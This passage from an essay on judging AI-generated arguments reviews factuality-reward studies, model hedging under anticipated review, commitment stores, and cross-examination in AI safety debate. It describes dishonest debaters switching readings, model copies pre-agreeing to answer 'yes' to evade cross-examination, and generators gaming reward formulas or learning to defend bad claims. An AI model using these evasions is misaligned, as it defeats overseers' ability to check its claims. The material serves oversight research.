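Developers can also make a model less specific on purpose. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) describes a method for rewriting uncertain claims as more general ones, and reports a clear trade-off between factuality and specificity on two question sets. This is caution rather than evasion, because the model's uncertainty prompts the change, not a critic's refutation. But a reader who sees only the general claim can't tell which prompted it.

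A better reward can improve both accuracy and specificity. "Barack Obama was born in the United States" and "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu" are both true, but the second says more. In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) sorted the correct answers to 3,000 questions into levels, with the most informative at level 1. The reward was 1/√j for a correct answer at level j, 0 for declining to answer, and −1 for a wrong answer.

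After this training, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on one test rose from 61.1% to 74.8%, and its informativeness score, which took account of the level of the answer, rose from 53.4 to 64.2. Much of the improvement in accuracy needed no training. When Cohen and colleagues asked the original model to be as informative as possible and to decline when it didn't know, it scored 71.2% for accuracy and 56.8 for informativeness. Compared with this prompting, training added 3.6 points to accuracy and 7.4 to informativeness.

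Even with this reward, an unsure model can do better by giving a less specific answer. Suppose a model is 99% sure that Obama was born in the United States, a level 3 answer, and 60% sure of the hospital, a level 1 answer. Naming the country has an expected reward of 0.56, and naming the hospital only 0.20. The hospital becomes the better choice once the model is about 78% sure of it. This seems reasonable, since the model should leave out detail it doesn't have grounds for.

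The five versions of the claim about lying, from "whoever lies intends to deceive" down to "people who lie may want, at least a little, to deceive", form a similar series of levels. A judge could use these levels to reward stronger claims. But philosophy has no list of correct answers, so the judge would penalize claims that a critic seemed to refute, including some true ones.

### Experiments that count facts

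Other studies use "informativeness" or "detail" to mean the number of facts in an answer. By that standard, "born in the United States" and "born in Honolulu" are equally informative.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, trained a small model to write biographies in which a chosen share of the facts had to be correct. They made the training examples by deleting the facts in which the model had the lowest confidence. When they required complete accuracy, the trained model achieved it in 23.6% of its biographies, whereas the untrained model never did. At a given level of accuracy, the trained model also tended to include more facts than the untrained one. The study found the expected trade-off between accuracy and the number of facts, but its results don't show whether the remaining facts were the dull ones.

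*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compares several rewards for training Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often another model preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| What the reward included | Factual precision | Correct claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
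| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding factuality alone can teach a model to give much shorter, less detailed answers. Yet in this comparison, the number of correct claims rose when they rewarded only precision, probably because of the reward formula. An answer with F correct claims out of T earned F/(T + 1), where the 1 prevents division by zero. One correct claim out of one would therefore earn 0.5, while fifty out of fifty would earn 0.98. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) points out that this formula favours longer answers at the same level of precision.

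In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model's answers became less relevant rather than less informative. Asked about a man called Leon Wildes, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then made a long series of true statements about immigration law. These statements rule out a great deal, so the answer had plenty of content, but little of it was about Wildes. Adding relevance to the reward largely fixed the problem. A judge of philosophical arguments would need a similar check, because a generator could surround a weak claim about lying with strong but irrelevant claims about courts.

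Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce Chen's method and four others. On the same test, none gave a substantial gain over the untrained model. One method, FAITH, had the highest precision on biographies, at 37.4% compared with 35.1% for the untrained model. But the model trained with FAITH answered in a single short sentence, with an average of 0.4 supported claims instead of 12. This looks like an extreme case of the predicted retreat. However, FAITH trained the model on short answers to factual questions, which probably taught it to be brief whether or not brevity made it safer.

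Their version of Chen's method used only a tenth of the original training, so its weak results don't refute the original ones. For every method that gave long answers, they also found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of those answers. That figure is probably too high, because when two of the researchers checked a sample, the model used to judge relevance had been right about only 55% of the claims it marked irrelevant.

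Answers can become more accurate and include more facts when training rewards both. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training raised a model's factual precision from 0.88 to nearly 0.98 while its answers also covered more of the facts it knew. The training rewarded these same scores, so an independent test might find smaller gains. Still, one would expect this result if the second premise is false, since the reward no longer depended on accuracy alone.

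### Hedging when a model expects criticism

In the factual experiments, no critic raises objections to an argument. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), in which 12 models revised paragraphs from computer science papers, comes closer. It roughly measured lost content by the share of the original claims that a model softened, since a softened claim excludes less. It measured hedging by the number of qualifications per 100 words that nothing in the source paragraph supported.

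They varied the request to see what caused the changes. When they asked six of the models only to polish the paragraphs, the models softened between 3% and 11% of the claims. When they asked for paragraphs that would hold up under peer review, or that would address a reviewer's likely concerns, the models softened between 14% and 33%. Asking the models to maximise the chance of acceptance produced far fewer unsupported qualifications than asking them to address reviewers' concerns. But asking for scientific accuracy, without mentioning review, brought GPT-6 Astra to about 80% of its level when the request mentioned peer review. The models seem to have responded mainly to the prospect of somebody checking the claims.

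Judges may reward this hedging. AI reviewers gave higher scores to rewrites that addressed reviewers' concerns, and lower scores when Liao and colleagues removed only the qualifications. In a small study, human readers found the same rewrites harder to read. A developer who used such reviewers to select drafts would therefore reward hedging directly, as well as through survival, which is worse than the second premise assumes.

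However, repeated criticism did not make the models retract steadily more claims. In another experiment, each model reviewed a paragraph and revised it to address its own review, three times. The table shows the share of the authors' original claims retracted in each version.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.2% | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.3% | 21.4% | 17.4% |
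| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.3% | 24.3% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.8% | 14.5% | 10.2% |

Only Claude Opus 5.5 retreated further each round, and it started from a much lower level. Its unsupported qualifications also rose steadily, from 0.54 to 0.70 per 100 words, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, rose in the second round and then fell almost to their starting level. The GPT models retreated most in the first round, and Astra's retractions became less common after that. Three of these models added almost no unsupported qualifications when they only polished the text for three rounds.

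This counts against the idea that every extra objection must remove more content, but it doesn't test the argument directly. The models revised one paragraph at a time, and nobody discarded the versions that failed. A model that revises can also restore a claim it softened earlier, which a selection process can't do once it has discarded a draft. Three rounds may also be too few to show a loss of content.

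Studies of philosophical material leave the same gap. Neither the Amsterdam researchers who questioned models about moral dilemmas nor Drucker and Mahowald measured how much the final claims excluded. To test this directly, a developer could have one generator write several hundred claims about lying, then group those that survive one, five and twenty objections from the same critic. People who don't know which group a claim came from would then say which of a fixed set of cases it excludes. They should also assess whether each successful objection was valid, so that the developer can distinguish content lost by removing false claims from content lost by penalizing strong ones.

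## Fixing claims in advance and tracking them under criticism

Many evasions work only because nobody remembers exactly what the defender claimed before the objection. If the judge has the earlier version in writing, the defender can't quietly turn "whoever lies" into "most people who lie", or change what "deceive" means. Philosophers have worked on rules for keeping such a record since 1970. AI debate researchers later found a way to ask a model what it meant as if the objection had not yet been raised.

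### Commitment stores

In his 1970 book *Fallacies*, the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin, who wrote his doctorate under Popper, treated conversations as games in which each speaker has a commitment store, a public list of the statements the speaker has accepted. According to McMaster University's notes on the book, Hamblin explained fallacies such as begging the question as violations of the game's rules.

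Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, treats a commitment as something we infer from what people say and do, not as a state of mind like belief. This definition suits language models because a judge can record what a model has asserted without deciding whether it believes anything.

In one of Hamblin's games, a speaker can say "no commitment" to remove a statement from their commitment store. If the store contains both a statement and its negation, the other speaker can say "resolve", and the first must then give up one of them. But Walton found that in a game of Hamblin's with no rules for winning or losing, a speaker could answer "no commitment" to every question and never take a position.

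To close it, he added a hidden list of commitments to his own games. If a speaker denies a commitment on the hidden list, it moves to the public list, where the opponent can use it as a premise. In ordinary arguments, critics have to infer such commitments from a person's words and behaviour. For example, readers can tell what "lie" means in the essay on the frightened witness only from how the essay uses the word.

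### When a defender may take something back

Walton and the philosopher Erik Krabbe studied retraction in their 1995 book *Commitment in Dialogue*. Krabbe's *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (1999) summarises and extends their account. If speakers can withdraw anything at any time, nobody can build an argument on what they have said. In one of his examples, a speaker admits that a man is trustworthy. When the other speaker concludes that they must accept the man's statement, the first replies that perhaps he isn't trustworthy after all.

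Banning retraction would be just as bad, because a discussion resolves a disagreement only if someone gives up either the disputed claim or their doubts about it. A person who never retracts anything, even when faced with cogent arguments, is hardly reasonable.

Walton and Krabbe's answer is to allow many retractions but attach consequences to them. The rules depend on what the speaker is taking back:

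- An assertion is a statement that the speaker has to defend if challenged. The speaker can usually withdraw it without explaining why, but may also have to withdraw other statements.
- A mere concession is a statement that the speaker lets the other side use, with no duty to defend it. In a relaxed discussion, the speaker can often withdraw it freely.
- A presumption is a concession that the speaker can withdraw only by giving a reason.
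- Some concessions are fixed. A speaker who rejects one has left that discussion and may have to start another.

Krabbe uses a conversation about skating to show how withdrawing one reason can require withdrawing another. Peter says that the fine skating weather will last, because John told him that the almanac predicts it. Olga asks how reliable the almanac is, so Peter drops it and points to weather reports instead. He then has to drop John's testimony too, since it mattered only as evidence of what the almanac said. If Olga then questions John's honesty, she is attacking an argument that Peter no longer makes. The rule covers only reasons that depend on one another, so a separate argument for the same conclusion can stand.

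Peter may keep his forecast while he changes his reasons for it. A judge of selected arguments should be stricter and require the conclusion to be withdrawn until a new argument supports it, because readers may see a text in which the old reasons have been removed but not replaced.

### Questioning a copy that hasn't heard the objection

Human debaters can't forget what has happened since they made a claim, but a developer can restart a language model from an earlier point. The OpenAI team that ran the physics debates used this idea against debaters who changed the meaning of a word under questioning, as in the argument that counted the prime number 5 twice. They called it cross-examination:

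1. The dishonest debater makes a claim that has two readings.
2. The honest debater asks a copy of the opponent what the claim means. The copy has seen the debate only up to that claim, so it doesn't know which part of the argument the honest debater will attack.
3. If copies of the opponent consistently give the same reading, the honest debater attacks whichever step is false on that reading.
4. If they give different readings, the honest debater quotes the contradiction to the judge.

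The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers a debater quotes. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a formal definition in which the copies can't communicate. It also notes that developers can enforce this with a language model simply by removing messages from its context.

Cross-examination in effect makes a generator state which reading of "lying involves deception" it is using before it receives the objection, so it can't choose the reading to suit the objection. If the generator has no settled reading and each copy picks one of the two at random, there is a 94% chance that five copies won't all choose the same one.

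The team thought cross-examination helped in several of their debates but gave no counts. They couldn't copy their human debaters, so they devised two substitutes. In one, a debater who gives an unexpected answer has to confirm it, and both debaters replay the debate from the point the question was about. In the other, which they had not tested, each debater has a partner who waits outside the room and can later say what an earlier claim meant.

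### From PSPACE to NEXP

Complexity theory can describe how much cross-examination adds. *AI safety via debate* (2018), which proposed the method, models the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some power of the question's length. Such a judge alone can settle the questions in a class called P. If one debater supplies an answer that the judge can check, such as a completed sudoku, the judge can settle the questions in NP. If two debaters with unlimited computing power take turns for many rounds and both play perfectly, the judge can settle the questions in PSPACE, which contains every question that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

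Debate without cross-examination can only decide problems in PSPACE, because a computer could work out who wins by trying all the possible moves in turn, using only enough memory for about one transcript at a time.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that with cross-examination, the class becomes NEXP, where proofs can be exponentially long. Suppose a short rule describes a network of 2¹⁰⁰ points, and a dishonest debater falsely claims that three colours are enough to colour it without giving two linked points the same colour. Nobody could write the colouring down. A debater who hears all the questions can invent colours as they go, naming two different ones whenever somebody asks about a linked pair. Cross-examination questions separate copies of the debater, which can't coordinate like this. They have to follow one fixed colouring or risk contradicting one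 another, and any fixed colouring will give some linked pair the same colour. An honest debater with unlimited computing power can work out which pair.

The result depends heavily on that assumption. *AI safety via debate* warns that its comparisons with complexity classes are only analogies, and that we shouldn't expect any practical machine learning system to handle everything in PSPACE. A real debater may know that a colouring must fail somewhere without being able to find the place, so cross-examination doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

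Under similar idealised conditions, the judge may have to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts the bits of the transcript that the judge must inspect. For a class of problems closely related to PSPACE, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so squaring the length roughly doubles the reading. As in the debate with a fully written-out argument, the judge checks only the disputed step.

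### Ways round cross-examination

One reader of the OpenAI team's report proposed that a debater should lose outright if two copies of it answered a yes-or-no question differently, then noticed that an opponent could ask a question so obscure that honest copies would disagree. If honest copies agree only half the time on such a question, asking it gives a dishonest opponent an even chance of winning. Ordinary questions are also risky if there are enough of them. If honest copies agree on each question 99% of the time, independently of the others, there is an 18% chance that they will disagree on at least one of 20.

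A contradiction should therefore count only if it affects the argument. The judge then has to decide whether two answers really differ, which can be easy, as with "dog" and "canine", or hard. The rule also lets the dishonest debater claim that a contradiction is irrelevant.

Another reader pointed out that copies could agree in advance to answer "yes" to everything. A developer could counter this by randomly reversing the question, so that one copy is asked "Is the animal a dog?" and the other "Is the animal not a dog?" A debater can also refuse to answer, perhaps by saying the question is badly framed. The team replied that a debater who won't say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to use that claim later.

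A copy might also predict the rest of the debate. This is a realistic worry when a developer trains a generator against a fixed critic, because the generator can learn which objection usually follows which claim. Prediction lets it choose the safer reading in advance, but it still can't switch readings between objections. Varying the critics would make prediction harder.

Cross-examination rewards debaters for coordinating with their own copies while being hard for the opponent to predict. The team worried that this game might have no stable solution, so training could behave strangely.

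### Evidence from researchers and forecasters

Scientists often preregister a study by publishing a dated plan of its hypotheses and methods before seeing the results. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. In 2021 Anne Scheel and two colleagues compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

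Part of this gap may come from the choice of hypotheses. More than half of the registered reports were replications, and researchers may use the format for ideas they doubt. But even among registered reports of original studies, only half supported their first hypothesis. The format also both fixes the claim and ensures that failures reach readers. A developer who fixed a generator's claims but published only those that survived criticism would get just part of the benefit.

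Clinical trials show what can happen when a record exists but few people check it. Researchers register the outcomes by which they will judge a treatment, such as deaths within a year. In 2019 Ben Goldacre and colleagues reported that they had checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals. On average, each paper correctly reported 76% of its registered primary outcomes and 55% of its secondary ones, and added about five outcomes without saying they were new. Each added outcome gives a useless treatment another chance to look good by luck. Goldacre's team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, and the journals published only 23 letters.

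In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied 284 experts who had committed themselves to political forecasts. Events they called impossible happened about 15% of the time, and events they called certain failed to happen about 25% of the time.

Tetlock also asked some of them beforehand how likely various outcomes would be if their own view of a situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. These answers imply how far the expert should later change their mind. Suppose an expert is 70% confident that a regime is fundamentally stable. She gives it a 20% chance of collapsing within five years if she is right and 80% if she is wrong. If it collapses, her confidence should fall to

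(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 37%.

Experts whose forecasts failed generally changed their minds much less than their own earlier answers required. They said that the predicted event had nearly happened, that it would still happen later, that an unforeseeable shock had interfered, or that they had made the right mistake. Some of these excuses may have been true, but experts whose forecasts came true were much less inclined to say that they had nearly been wrong. Many experts also misremembered their forecasts as closer to what happened than they were, which is a good reason to keep a written record of forecasts even when people are trying to be honest.

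### Whether a plan makes a test more severe

Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, argues that preregistration doesn't help people assess whether a test is severe in Popper's sense. Popper measured the severity of a test by

p(e, hb) / p(e, b),

where p(e, hb) is the probability of the evidence e given the hypothesis h and background knowledge b, and p(e, b) is its probability given b alone. Suppose e is that most people call the spokesman who denies an invasion on television a liar. If this has a probability of 0.9 given some definition of lying and 0.3 without it, the severity is 3. It is 3 whether the defender wrote the prediction down before the survey or made it up afterwards.

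Popper required a sincere attempt at refutation, but Rubin stresses that this was a rule about tests rather than about anyone's state of mind. A test is sincere if researchers use it to look for evidence that would be improbable given background knowledge, or to compare the hypothesis with an accepted rival that predicts something different. Popper expected biased scientists to have colleagues eager to refute them.

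On Mayo's account, severity also depends on how the defender selected the claim, because a defender who tries enough false definitions against the survey will probably find one that fits. Rubin accepts that a plan may help people assess severity in this sense. This sense also matters more for selected arguments, because a search may have adapted them to the same critic Popper would have relied on to refute them.

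Another of Rubin's objections applies more directly. Researchers often allow themselves to depart from a preregistered plan when the data give them a good reason. He argues that nobody then knows how often the procedure would let a false hypothesis pass, so the plan doesn't make severity in Mayo's sense easier to assess either. A developer who let a generator amend its claims whenever an objection seemed to justify it would have the same problem. One answer is to apply Popper's rule about definitions to every amendment and to add some objections that the generator hasn't seen.

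### A claim record for the essay on lying

A claim record lists what a defender has asserted, the sense in which they asserted it, and what they have withdrawn. Before it receives any objections, the generator should fill in the claim, its sense and the cases that would refute it. Here is a record for the essay on the frightened witness, assuming its writer responds honestly.

| Entry | Before the objection | After the objection |
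|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whoever lies intends to deceive. | Most people who lie intend to deceive. |
| Sense | To lie is to assert what one believes false. To deceive is to make somebody believe something false. | Unchanged |
| What would refute it | One person who lies without intending to deceive | A sound survey in which at least half of liars had no such intention |
| Objection | None yet | The frightened witness lies and hopes to deceive nobody. |
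| Change | None yet | "Whoever lies" becomes "most people who lie". The writer accepts that the first claim was false. |
| Support for the claim | Liars present as true what they believe false. | Evidence about why people lie, still to come |
| Conclusions | The witness hasn't lied. He doesn't deserve a liar's punishment. Jurors should suspect that a lying witness wants to deceive them. | The writer withdraws the two conclusions about the witness. The advice to jurors stands if the evidence supports the new claim. |

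If the essay later says that the frightened man "told no lie", the judge can point to the withdrawn conclusion and ask for a new argument. If the writer instead changes the meaning of "lie", the judge can restate the old and new claims without that word and compare what they rule out.

The record also needs to include the objections that the writer rejects, with the reason for each. Many objections are invalid, as in the counterexample game, and a writer who accepted them all would make the essay worse. Anyone who summarises the essay should work from the latest version in the record, so that the summary keeps the qualifications on careful claims.

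### Systems that track claims and contradictions

Developers have begun to give language models rules of the kind that Hamblin proposed. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) describes a system with public commitments and an explicit move for retracting them. In *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025), each participant has a commitment store, and a shared store summarises what they have all agreed on. Retracting a statement removes it from the speaker's store, and from the shared store if the speaker's agreement had put it there. For catching evasions, it would be better to keep the statement and mark it as withdrawn, because a judge can't recognise when a speaker returns to a claim that has been deleted from the record.

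*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) may be the closest existing system to a claim record. Built for people who work with many documents, it splits an argument into its claim, the evidence, the rule that makes the evidence relevant, the support for that rule, any qualifiers, and the conditions under which the claim may fail. It lists qualifiers separately, so a reader could see at once that somebody had added "usually". A language model can suggest changes, but they take effect only when a person accepts them. People edit a separate working version, which leaves the arguments extracted from the documents unchanged.

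Vink and colleagues tried GroundWork with four experts, in consulting, product development, law and immunology. They report that it made arguments easier to inspect and revise, but that its fixed structure sometimes conflicted with the flexible way experts work. No generator in the study was trying to get an argument past the experts, so the study does not show how well such a record would withstand one that was.

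*Cross-Examiner* (2025) looks for contradictions automatically. It breaks a model's answer to a multiple-choice question and the model's explanation into simple facts. It uses these facts to write yes-or-no questions, along with the answers the model should give if its explanation holds. It then asks the model the questions and flags answers that don't match. A flag could also mean that the system misread the explanation, so a judge should check what the model originally wrote.

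Consistent answers can still be wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies errors that a model repeats every time it is asked. Methods that treat agreement among a model's answers as a sign of truth can't reliably catch these errors, so the study uses a second model. A generator's claim that the frightened witness secretly hopes to deceive the jury could stay the same through every cross-examination about its meaning, and the judge would still have to ask for evidence that the witness has this hope.

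### The costs of holding people to their words

If a judge penalises every change in the record, a generator will learn to defend bad claims. Suppose the penalty is 2 points for conceding an objection and 5 for contesting it and losing. The generator then does better to contest any objection that the judge has less than a 40% chance of upholding. A judge that often fails to recognise valid objections would therefore train the generator to contest them.

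Not penalizing concessions causes the opposite problem if the judge also rewards bold opening claims, because the generator can open with the strongest claim it can produce and give it up at the first objection. A judge can avoid both problems by scoring only the final version, according to how well it stands up to objections, how much it rules out and which of the essay's conclusions it still supports. Weakening a claim then lowers the defender's score only by as much as the claim has lost on these criteria. A writer who replaces "whoever lies intends to deceive" with a better account of lying may lose nothing.

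Fixing claims too early can also stop a writer from exploring. Walton and Krabbe's model avoids this by placing strict exchanges inside a more relaxed discussion. If one speaker refuses to concede something that seems to follow from their position, the other can demand a strict exchange about it, in which neither may take anything back. Similarly, a developer could let a generator change its drafts freely and fix its claims just before the final test. The developer would still have to count the abandoned drafts, because survival is weaker evidence when the generator has had many attempts.

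The record also creates an incentive for a generator to make vague claims from the start, because a claim like "Lying is bound up with deception" will never need an amendment. Rubin notes the same problem with preregistration, where readers are less likely to spot departures from a loose plan. Some researchers have therefore proposed writing plans partly as computer code that analyses the data and evaluates the result automatically.

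For a philosophical claim, the nearest equivalent is a list of verdicts on particular cases. Before any objections arrive, several readers could independently apply the claim to the witness, the spokesman and the hostage. If they disagree about what it implies, the judge should send the claim back for clarification. Some disagreement about borderline cases is harmless, as long as the essay's conclusions don't depend on them.

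A list written in advance can't include every case that critics will think of. When a new one comes up, the judge can give a fresh copy of the generator the record and a description of the case, but not the objection, and ask whether the case would refute the claim. If the copy's answer is yes and the defender's is no, either the record was too vague or the defender has changed the claim. Asking several copies helps to tell which. If they all answer yes, the claim has probably changed, and if their answers differ, the wording was probably too loose.
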